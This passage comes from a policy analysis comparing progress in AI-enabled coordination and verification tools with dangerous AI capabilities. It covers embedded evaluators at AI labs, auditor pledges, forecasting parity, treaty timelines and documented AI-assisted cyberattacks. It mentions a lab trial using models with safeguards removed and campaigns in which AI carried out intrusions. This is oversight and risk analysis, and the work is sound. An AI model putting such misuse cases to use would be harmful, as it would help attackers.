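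OpenAI's terms are tighter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce staff approved by OpenAI get six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about that model. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce accepts no payment and can report which requests OpenAI refused.

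Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits on its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise.

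Evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They also choose their own reviewers.

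METR has shown some willingness to criticise its host. In May, it wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

This work takes a lot of skilled labour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) commits six people for four months to part of one company's work. Permanent teams of six at six companies would need 36 people, about an eighth of the IAEA's regularly deployed inspectors. That seems a manageable number for two governments that want an agreement, though a treaty would also have to cover companies in the other country.

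### The auditors due by 31 December

A US government initiative may soon extend outside checks to more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House's accord on AI in September 2026. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

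The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Anthropic and OpenAI may also be able to meet the first date with their current evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling the accord. The appointments at the other four companies will therefore be more informative, especially if the contracts let the auditors publish.

The auditors could count as monitoring bodies once the companies hire them, if they have a mandate to check compliance with the accord. METR's team at Anthropic comes close, although its job is to assess risk, not to enforce an agreed limit. **None of these organisations acts as a monitoring body between rival states.** All six companies are American, and a Chinese official would have little reason to trust a redacted report by an evaluator chosen by an American company.

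### A signpost for mutual acceptance

The best evidence that rivals can check an AI agreement would be two of them accepting the same answer about the same place. A testable version would be:

This indicator is met if the United States and China each state in an official document that they accept the result of the same check, done by the same method, on the same AI data centre.

The check must also meet these conditions:

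- The site has at least 10,000 advanced chips, so that passing the check matters.
- The check covers something that the site could fail, such as the declared number of chips or a limit on training.
- Experts from both countries have examined the equipment and tried to cheat it.
- The inspectors return at least once within a year.

A single site in one country would be enough to meet this signpost. Reciprocal inspections would be stronger evidence, but requiring them would delay the signal. The table compares the signpost with the auditors due in December.

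| Test | Six companies hire auditors | Rivals accept the same check |
|---|---|---|
| Appears early | Yes, by 31 December 2026 if the companies keep their word | Moderately, since it could come before a full treaty but only after long technical talks |
| Much likelier if coordination is ahead | No, companies have domestic reasons to hire auditors | Yes, because each state accepts an answer that might hurt it |
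| Visible to outsiders | Mostly, though contracts and findings may stay private | Yes, if both governments publish their statements |
| Hard to game | No, a company can relabel an existing contract | Mostly, though two governments could stage a visit to a harmless site |
| A decision depends on it | Whether legislators should require audits | Whether to negotiate a binding limit on AI development |

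A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two indicators differ on the second test. It again starts from a 30 per cent chance that coordination is ahead. If the chance that all six companies hire auditors is 95 per cent when coordination is ahead and 90 per cent when it is behind, seeing them do so raises the estimate only to 31 per cent. If the chance that the United States and China accept a shared check is 20 per cent when coordination is ahead and 2 per cent when it is behind, seeing them accept one raises the estimate to 81 per cent.

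A joint trial would be an earlier but weaker sign. Engineers from both countries could build a small mock data centre in a neutral country, take turns hiding forbidden training runs in it, and publish how many the other side found. Neither government would have to open a real site, and negotiators would have a measured error rate before deciding how strict a limit they could enforce.

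## Is coordination ahead or behind on the evidence so far?

By early December 2026, AI coordination tools were roughly level with dangerous capabilities in demonstrations and well behind them in use. Choosing different milestones can reverse the finding on demonstrations.

### The milestones in one table

The table covers 2022 to 5 December 2026. "Piloted" means the intended users tried a tool on real work for a limited time or in a limited group. For a danger, "demonstrated" is the date the capability crossed the threshold, even if the developer acted only as a precaution. "Fielded" is the date customers or the developer's own staff could use the capability. A dash means there is no separate date.

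| Capability | Side | Demonstrated | Piloted | Fielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tremors to explosions (NET-VISA) | Coordination | Before 2022 | Before 2022 | Used by analysts since about 2020, but not fully operational in June 2023 |
| Reviewing nuclear surveillance video | Coordination | By 2024 | — | Some IAEA use by January 2025; Euratom rollout in May 2026 |
| Help with known biological weapons | Danger | May 2025 (Anthropic), July 2025 (OpenAI), both precautionary | — | Same months |
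| Digesting papers for small climate delegations | Coordination | — | November 2025 | No |
| Checking where AI chips are | Coordination | By December 2025 | No | No |
| Cyberattack, High level | Danger | February 2026 | — | February 2026 |
| Preparing one side for talks | Coordination | — | — | By February 2026, in Germany |
| Outside tests of rival companies' internal models | Coordination | — | February–March 2026 | No |
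| Forecasting parity | Coordination | July 2026 | No | No |
| Cyberattack, Critical level | Danger | 7 August to 1 September 2026 | September 2026, with selected testers | Wider access planned |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Coordination | — | October–November 2026 | No |
| AI research at double speed | Danger | November 2026, partly a forecast | — | In Anthropic's own research |
| A shared AI tool in talks between rivals | Coordination | No | No | No |
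| Checks on an AI agreement between states | Coordination | No | No | No |

Dangerous capabilities reached users almost at once. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on the day it published the High rating for biology, and it released Astra two days after confirming the Critical rating. A company can decide alone to release a model, but rivals must both agree to use a shared tool.

### Counting the days

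The dates can be turned into a single number for any pair of milestones:

gap = date of the dangerous crossing − date of the coordination milestone

A positive gap means that coordination came first.

OpenAI's first High rating for biology came in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated 17 July 2025. Fortune (2025) confirms that no earlier OpenAI product had this rating. The Forecasting Research Institute announced forecasting parity on 16 July 2026. The gap is −364 days, so parity came about a year after the rating.

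The answer is the opposite for Astra's Critical rating for cyberattack. Parity came 22 days before OpenAI's first warning on 7 August 2026 and 47 days before the confirmation on 1 September.

The positive result is less secure than the negative one. OpenAI's biology rating was a precaution, so the ability itself may have arrived later, but only a delay of more than a year would reverse the result. In the Astra case, a shift of a few weeks would reverse the result, and the date of parity is uncertain by more than that. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. Bots also nearly tied with professionals in Metaculus' spring contest. All the contest's questions had answers by May, but the analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), came out on 2 September. The near-tie came about three months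 before OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating if dated from May, but one day after if dated from publication.

Good Judgment would reject the July date because the human baseline is too old. If superforecasters are clearly ahead in the institute's new round, AI has not yet matched them on that test, and both gaps are negative.

### Replacing demonstrations with use

No public record shows a government or monitoring body routinely relying on AI forecasts of this quality in its dealings with a rival. The fielded date for forecasting is therefore after 5 December 2026, at least 506 days after the biology rating and at least 95 days after Astra's confirmed Critical rating. Measured by fielded date, forecasting's small lead over Astra becomes a deficit, which grows each day until such use begins.

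The result is different for inspection tools. The IAEA was using AI on surveillance footage to some extent by the time its *Emerging Technologies Workshop* ended on 29 January 2025. Euratom's tool came later. On 19 May 2026, the Joint Research Centre said the rollout was under way.

| Coordination milestone | Gap to High biology (17 July 2025) | Gap to Critical cyber (1 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
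| Forecasting parity, demonstrated | −364 days | +47 days |
| Forecasting parity, fielded | −506 days or worse | −95 days or worse |
| Video review, some use at the IAEA | +169 days or better | +580 days or better |
| Video review, Euratom rollout | −306 days | +105 days |

Someone could cite the IAEA row as evidence that coordination is ahead, or the row above it as evidence that coordination is behind. The IAEA row is a poor guide to the dangers in the column headings, because software that spots a cask of reactor fuel on video does nothing about pathogens or computer networks.

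### Does the choice of thresholds decide the answer?

A critic could call the exercise arbitrary. OpenAI and the forecasting researchers chose their standards for different purposes, and nobody set "as accurate as a superforecaster" and "finds unknown flaws in many well-protected systems" to be equally difficult or important. If the forecasting milestone were the stricter parity test proposed earlier, which no AI system has passed, coordination would be behind in both worked cases.

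The critic is right that a single gap proves very little. But even without a common scale, we can check whether each coordination tool can do the job a particular danger requires, and whether many gaps mostly point in the same direction.

We can judge whether coordination is ahead or behind by starting from a danger, asking what agreement would reduce it, and checking whether the tools for that agreement exist. We couldn't tell by comparing when AI first helped rivals coordinate with when it first created a danger, just as a town can't tell from the date it bought its first fire engine whether its ladders reach the top floor of its tallest building.

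Whether coordination is ahead depends on details of the danger that a threshold leaves out. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts AI crises into loss of control, power concentration, biology and cyber, and varies the details within each class. Its biological scenarios differ in whether anyone intends the harm, whether the user is authorised to use the AI for that purpose, and whether access is concentrated or widespread. If two governments control the only dangerous models, an agreement to inspect each other could address most of the danger. If thousands of people can download an equivalent model, inspecting each other's data centres would achieve much less, and the governments would also need to agree on controls over everyone else.

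By this test, coordination is behind on both new dangers of late 2026. Rivals worried about Critical cyber models would want to test each other's models and safeguards, but outside evaluators have done this only at companies that let them in. Rivals worried about automated AI research would want to know what each other's data centres are running, but engineers have only detailed proposals for finding out. The inspection tools in routine use mostly address the older danger of nuclear weapons.

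AI forecasts may have been as accurate as rivals needed in some disputes well before July 2026. In the earlier bargaining example, a forecast only had to close a third of the distance between the two sides' estimates for them to reach a deal. But rivals lack a forecast that both of them believe, and none of the accuracy contests measures whether rivals believe a forecast.

Deciding what a danger calls for also takes judgement. Someone who expects better network defences to contain AI cyberattacks will see less need for an agreement, and will think the missing tools matter less. But evidence can help settle that disagreement because it is about the world, unlike a dispute over whether superforecasting is "as hard as" hacking.

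### Sixteen pairs

The other reply is to calculate many gaps and look at their direction. The numbers below are the gaps, in months, between four coordination milestones, each dated to its first demonstration or pilot, and four crossings.

| | High biology, July 2025 | High cyber, February 2026 | Critical cyber, September 2026 | AI research, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear video review, by December 2024 | +7 | +14 | +21 | +23 |
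| Chip location software, by December 2025 | −5 | +2 | +9 | +11 |
| Outside tests of rival companies' models, March 2026 | −8 | −1 | +6 | +8 |
| Forecasting parity, July 2026 | −12 | −5 | +2 | +4 |

Coordination came first in 11 of the 16 pairs. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the 16 gaps come from only eight dates, so one wrong date affects four of them. The count also depends on which rows are included. A row for NET-VISA would add four positive gaps, and a row for a shared AI tool in peace talks would add four negative ones.

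The passage of time also biases the comparison towards coordination. Once a tool exists, it comes before every later crossing, so the number of positive gaps in the right-hand columns would rise year after year even if nobody built another coordination tool. Analysts could reduce this bias by pairing each crossing only with tools that address it, which means going back to the question of need, and by listing the pairs before they know the dates.

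With fielded dates, coordination leads in only four of the same 16 pairs, down from 11. All four are in the row for nuclear video review, because rivals do not yet routinely rely on any of the other three tools. Switching to fielded dates could only have lowered the count, since nobody can use a tool routinely before it works. But the size of the drop shows how much of coordination's apparent progress has yet to reach the people who would use it.

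### Comparing use with use

That last comparison is unfair to coordination because a threshold crossing measures what a model can do in a laboratory, while a fielded date measures what an institution has done. Institutions are slow, so coordination will almost always look late.

Public access to a dangerous model is one possible counterpart to a fielded coordination tool. In August 2026 OpenAI updated ChatGPT for everyone, including free users, with models that it treated as High in both cyberattack and biology. But OpenAI put safeguards on those models, and almost none of its customers want to hurt anyone. Documented misuse is a better counterpart because it shows that someone has used a dangerous capability for harm, much as a fielded tool shows that someone has used a coordination capability for good.

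*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is the fullest public database of reported cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or credibly may have. It lists 5 attacks from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. AI's role has grown too. It carried out part of the attack itself, rather than only assisting a person, in none of the attacks from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026.

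The database counts reports, so part of the rise may come from security firms searching more thoroughly. Its compilers grade 146 of the 289 cases as confirmed, and 201 have only one independent publisher as a source. Many of the early cases are frauds that used a faked voice or face, which are much less serious than an attack that shuts down a power grid.

Investigators at the AI companies describe the same trend. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers had begun to use AI-enabled malware in live operations. A year later, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a growing move from simple prompting to teams of AI agents that work on their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some by suspected state-sponsored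 groups, criminals and spyware sellers.

One of those groups, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, used AI at every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, including embassies and diplomatic missions. This kind of misuse could directly set back coordination, because a government that suspects its rival of reading its diplomats' mail has good reason to refuse a shared AI tool.

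In cyberattack, measuring from reported misuse instead of crossings gives coordination less time. Google's report of AI-enabled malware came three months before OpenAI first treated a model as High in that area, and 253 days before the announcement of forecasting parity. Attackers did not wait for the most dangerous models. Anthropic found that they used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that its more powerful Fable and Mythos models featured in only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Coordination is therefore behind in cyberattack when misuse is compared with use for coordination, at least if the standard is a tool that rivals rely on together.

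In biology, neither coordination nor catastrophe has a date yet. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* says that Anthropic's report includes five cases of research that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and that the company banned accounts in response. But The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers meant any harm, since the same work can lead to vaccines. These cases are closer to suspicious activity than to an attack. The year's delay in the first worked case is therefore measured from a precaution, and coordination could still come before the harm that the precaution was meant to prevent.

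Severity matters as well as date. Most of the documented cyber misuse is theft, spying and fraud, which governments have long tolerated from one another. It is fairer to compare that misuse with the modest tools inspectorates already use than with a treaty that rivals verify with AI. An attack that caused mass harm would be a closer match for such a treaty. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) treats such an attack by terrorists as credible but still to come, and makes nine predictions about how the first one may happen.

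There may never be one clear date to use. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. If harm builds up like that, analysts will have to compare rates, such as AI-assisted attacks per year and joint uses of AI by rivals per year. An imperfect count of attacks is available because security companies earn money by finding and publicising them, but nobody publishes a count of joint uses.

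## Which signals would come early enough to act on?

A government can use a signal only if enough time remains to hear about it, decide what to do and build the response. As a formula:

lead time ≥ reporting delay + time to decide + time to build

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a signal appears 24 months before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. A government learns of the signal after 3 months, takes 6 months to choose a response, and needs 18 months to set up inspections. The inspections therefore begin 27 months after the signal, which is 3 months too late.

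Now suppose that the pace of AI progress doubles as soon as the signal appears. The capability arrives after 12 months instead of 24, but parliaments and budget committees move no faster, so the delays still add up to 27 months and the inspections begin 15 months late. This scenario is plausible, since METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled.

Building takes the longest, so doing some of it before the signal appears can save the most time. If the government has already built two-thirds of its inspection system by then, the delays fall to 15 months. The government would have nine months to spare at the old pace but would be three months late at the doubled pace.

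Reporting can be quick. The Forecasting Research Institute says a new AI system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it enters, with preliminary results after about ten days. Deciding on a response and building it usually take much longer, especially when several governments have to agree.

### How long treaties take

Eighteen months would be very fast for a treaty with inspections. Countries negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for 12 years before adopting it in 1992, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The convention took effect in April 1997, 180 days after the 65th country ratified it.

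| Agreement | Start | Text agreed | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not yet | Almost 33 years so far |
| North Korea's nuclear safeguards agreement | December 1985, when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | January 1992 | April 1992 | Over 6 years |
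| Early Notification Convention | April 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster | September 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |

The chemical weapons talks sped up after the United States proposed a draft treaty in 1984 and as chemical attacks continued in the Iran–Iraq War, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*. The treaty still took another 13 years to come into force.

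Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in under three years, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* lists nine that have not, including the United States, Russia and China. India objected to the ratification rule during the talks and blocked consensus, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote.

A standard text does not guarantee speed either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a country 18 months from the start of talks to bring its inspection agreement with the IAEA into force. North Korea brought its agreement into force more than six years after joining the treaty.

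The Early Notification Convention, which requires countries to warn others about a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders, is one of the fastest treaties on record to take effect. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* dates its adoption to 26 September 1986 and its entry into force to 27 October, 31 days later. But the treaty only requires countries to share information, not to admit inspectors, and they agreed to it after the Chernobyl disaster. Governments could plausibly agree as quickly to notify each other of AI accidents, but they would find it much harder to open their data centres to inspectors that fast.

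The date a treaty enters into force can exaggerate the delay. Countries set up the test-ban treaty's preparatory commission 70 days after adopting the text, and its sensors already monitor for explosions. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) describes all the signatories as compliant, although American officials have accused Russia and China of secret low-yield tests. Inspectors could help settle that dispute, but they cannot demand a visit to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. An AI agreement could avoid some of this wait if it needed only two ratifications and monitoring began as soon as both governments signed.

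Companies can act much sooner. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra within a day of finding that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. A signal one month ahead is therefore early enough for a company's safeguards, but at least several years too late for a treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Forecasts as an early warning

Expert forecasts could in principle give the longest notice, because people can make them before there is anything to observe. Forecasts of when AI would reach parity with superforecasters are a good test of this. On 23 February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. ForecastBench's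 trend line pointed to October 2026, and the institute announced parity in July.

Suppose a planner needed 27 months to prepare for that milestone. The experts' median left at least 46 months, so by that forecast the planner could have waited a year and a half before starting. Parity came in less than five months. The trend line was also too late, but only by about three months, and a planner who used it would have known that a 27-month response was already overdue.

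In fairness to the forecasters, the question was about beating the superforecasters, and the best systems were still a tenth of a point behind them in the autumn. Many respondents also thought AI would do well partly because the benchmark uses data-heavy questions and many systems get repeated attempts at it. One superforecaster expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard".

Public commentators disagreed even more widely. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported two predictions from that year about when AI would match top forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen's estimate of one or two years was much closer.

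Forecasters have made similar mistakes about AI progress in general. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters, the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening so early, and the experts 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Across all four AI tests that the institute examined, the averages were 9.7 per cent for superforecasters and 24.6 per cent for experts. On the tournament's other subjects, forecasters were sometimes too optimistic, for example about cheap hydrogen.

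Individual participants did no better overall than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Sempere (2023) points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that always predicting no change can produce an excellent record until something important happens. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year and happens in the fiftieth. A forecaster who said 0 per cent every year has a perfect Brier score for the first 49 years, while one who correctly said 2 per cent scores slightly worse. Even after the catastrophe, their total penalties are 1 and 0.98, a very small difference given that only the second forecaster gave any warning.

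More recent forecasts have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a panel survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR put the figure at 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

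In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054. It solved one in September 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months, so anyone who plans around their statements can adjust for that delay.

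### The dangerous abilities surprised people most

Forecasts could be accurate on average across all of AI and still be wrong about the capabilities that matter here. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people, many of them worried about AI, forecast developments in 2025. They were almost exactly right about a very difficult mathematics test (40 per cent forecast, 40.7 actual) and close on a test of AI research tasks. But they expected the best score on a set of professional hacking challenges to be 62 per cent, and it was 82. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar weapons to High, which it did.

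Some respondents assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. That worry is reasonable for any signal that companies report themselves, but this time it made the forecasts worse.

Another study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most expected this only after 2030, but the study reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. The median expert had said that such a result would raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. The experts had therefore chosen an informative signal in advance, but expected it about five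 years too late.

Forecasts of what people will achieve with AI can err in the other direction and be too high. A trial in 2025 gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models, some with their safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish all three core tasks. Only 5.2 per cent did, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without AI, a difference that could easily have been chance. Superforecasters made the most accurate predictions and virologists the least accurate.

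There are other reasons not to assume that everything will come early. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI transforming its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to 75 per cent in July. At 75 per cent, an event 12 months away in the scenario would take 16 months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares test trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the trends imply that AI can handle tasks 33 times as long as those it can handle in use at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google.

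Political forecasts have a poor record too. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who predicted AI's technical progress well did much worse on politics and culture. The *AI 2027* scenario had China centralising its AI laboratories by mid-2026, for example, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Forecasters also can't extrapolate a trend to predict whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI.

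Together, these records suggest that planners should expect AI to pass tests of dangerous ability earlier than the median expert forecast, and that the recent trend is a better starting point. Planners have less reason to move up the date when rivals will use AI together, since that depends on politics and institutions. The lead time is therefore probably shorter than comparing the two expert medians would suggest.

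### How steady progress can produce a sudden danger

Early warning is difficult partly because a dangerous ability usually combines several simpler ones. Each can improve gradually while the combination quickly goes from almost useless to reliable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has 20 independent steps and fails if any one of them fails. An AI system starts with an 80 per cent chance of success at each step, and its chance of failing a step halves every six months.

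| Months | Success at one step | Success at all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% |
| 6 | 90% | 12% |
| 12 | 95% | 36% |
| 18 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 24 | 98.75% | 78% |

In the first year, success at one step rises by less than a fifth, but success at the whole attack rises more than thirtyfold. An agency that tested only the whole attack would see a success rate of 1 per cent and might conclude that the danger was remote. If it measured each step instead, it could calculate the later rows of the table in advance.

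Results on the British cyber range Zero Energy went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to complete success with GPT-6 Astra, so the range itself gave no warning to an observer waiting for the first success. Irregular's smaller challenges gave more notice, because Sol had already succeeded at some of them.

The table exaggerates how much depends on perfect reliability, because a real attacker can often retry a failed step and one difficult step may matter more than the other 19. It also assumes that reliability keeps improving at every step, but one step might require something that better AI does not provide, such as access to a locked building.

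A danger that requires several different abilities begins only when AI has all of them. For example, an attack might need expert planning, long unsupervised work and the ability to avoid detection. If AI has the first two in 2026 and gains the third in 2028, the attack becomes possible in 2028, and by then the first two will have had two more years to improve. A missing ability delays the danger, but it can also make the eventual change more abrupt.

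This may be the situation in biology. The virology test measured knowledge that models already had in April 2025, while the laboratory trial suggested that novices still lacked something else, perhaps practical skill or the ability to use the advice. Repeating the trial with newer models is the obvious way to get an early signal. After seeing the first result, the forecasters expected about 7 per cent of an AI-assisted group to succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. They said a fivefold advantage for the AI group would raise their estimate of the annual risk of a major outbreak from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent.

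If abilities arrive at different times, researchers can study each one before the combination exists. That helps if they know which abilities to watch and the gaps are long. But most of these abilities improve with the same general progress, so the gaps may be only one or two model releases. Testing each ability separately is still worthwhile because it lets people estimate roughly when the combination will arrive, even if its arrival would otherwise seem sudden.

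### The signposts in order of lead time

The next table ranks the signposts from earlier sections by their probable lead time, meaning how long each would appear before rivals routinely use AI tools to keep an agreement about AI. Nobody has measured these lead times, so the ranges are rough judgements based on the order in which the events would have to happen and on how long institutions have taken in the past.

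| Signpost | Rough lead time | Enough for a 27-month response? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter forecasting parity, on diplomats' questions | 2 to 5 years | Probably |
| An inspectorate's normal use of a named AI tool in ten countries | 2 to 4 years | Probably |
| The United States and China accept the same check on an AI data centre | 1 to 3 years | Perhaps |
| Rivals' negotiating procedures name a shared AI tool | 6 to 18 months | No |
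| Rivals' joint statement names the tool that helped them agree | Up to 6 months | No |

The table leaves out ordinary forecasting parity and the six companies' outside auditors, which are early signals but weak evidence that coordination is ahead.

The top two signals also have a drawback, because governments could have an excellent forecasting system and a proven inspection tool for years without using either on an AI agreement. The shared data-centre check comes later but is much better evidence, because the two rivals would have begun to coordinate.

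Threshold crossings give short notice of danger. OpenAI first warned the public about Astra less than a month before releasing it. If open-weight models keep their current lag, that warning came about five to eight months before anyone could download an equivalent. Governments took roughly that long to bring the Early Notification Convention into force after Chernobyl, and negotiating inspections would take far longer. Even the best signposts in the table would therefore probably come too late for the spread of Astra-level hacking ability, though they could still be in time for dangers several years away.

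### Looking further upstream

Governments could get more notice by watching the preparations that have to come before these signposts. Four seem especially worth tracking.

**Money and staff at monitoring bodies** usually have to come before a tool enters routine use. NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* gives that body's budget as €80.5 million. One per cent of it, about €800,000 a year, would pay for a small team of engineers. A permanent budget line for such a team would be better evidence than a donation. The CTBTO may be relying more on donations, as its annual report for 2025 called voluntary support "increasingly critical" (CTBTO, 2026). Outsiders can already follow total budgets, but they would have to search the documents, and perhaps ask officials, to find out how much goes to AI.

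**Legal authority to use AI evidence** would show that governments expect to rely on a tool when they disagree. The test-ban treaty, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), lets a country request an inspection based on data from the monitoring network or on technical information it has lawfully gathered itself. An AI system can help analyse either, but the treaty dates from 1996 and has no rules about how far to trust a conclusion that only the AI system reached. It would be a useful sign if member countries decided how inspectors should document and defend such conclusions. There seems to be no public register of such decisions.

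**Joint test exercises between rivals**, such as the mock data centre described earlier, could come years before a treaty. Analysts could track the number of exercises, the countries taking part and the share of hidden violations that inspectors found. Nobody appears to publish these figures for AI, and American and Chinese engineers have no known programme of this kind.

**Measured skill at conditional forecasts** would show whether AI can advise negotiators on the consequences of an offer. Alexander reports that three forecasting companies, FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, already sell conditional forecasts as a feature, though there is not yet good evidence that these forecasts work. The Forecasting Research Institute's new measurement may supply some in early 2027. Alexander also estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems on ordinary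 questions. If the gap is similar for conditional questions, ministries around the world could have the skill soon after a specialist company demonstrates it.

| Upstream signal | What to record | Tracked in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | AI posts and tools in the regular budget | Partly, since published budgets rarely separate AI |
| Legal authority | Decisions on how inspectors may use AI findings | No known register |
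| Joint exercises | Rivals taking part and violations found | No known count |
| Conditional forecasting | Accuracy compared with superforecasters | Measurement under way |

Signals this early are individually weak, but several together can be informative. The following example uses **invented probabilities** and again starts from a 30 per cent chance that coordination is ahead. A permanent AI budget is 1.5 times as likely when coordination is ahead as when it is behind, a decision on AI evidence is twice as likely, and a joint exercise between rivals is four times as likely. Separately, these signals would raise the estimate to 39, 46 and 63 per cent. If they were independent of each other both when coordination is ahead and when it is behind, all three together would raise it to 84 per cent. That is slightly more than the accepted data-centre check did in the earlier example, and possibly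 years sooner. The true figure would be lower because the signals would not be fully independent; a brief thaw between two governments could produce all three. Signals from different years and institutions would be less likely to share a cause.

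## What should change when a signal appears?

A government that raised its estimate from 30 to 84 per cent but kept the same budget, staff and treaty proposals would have gained nothing from watching for signals. There are two main ways to tie a signal to an action in advance. An *if-then commitment* names a capability and the protections a developer must have in place once a model has that capability. An *adaptive plan* lists actions to take now and the signals that would change them.

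### Tripwires

Holden Karnofsky worked on if-then commitments with METR in 2023 and described them in two 2024 papers for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. He is married to Anthropic's president and has worked at the company full-time since January 2025, so he is not a neutral judge of its policies.

Karnofsky (2024) gives the general rule in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If an AI model has capability X (the *tripwire*), the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay the model if those protections are not ready.

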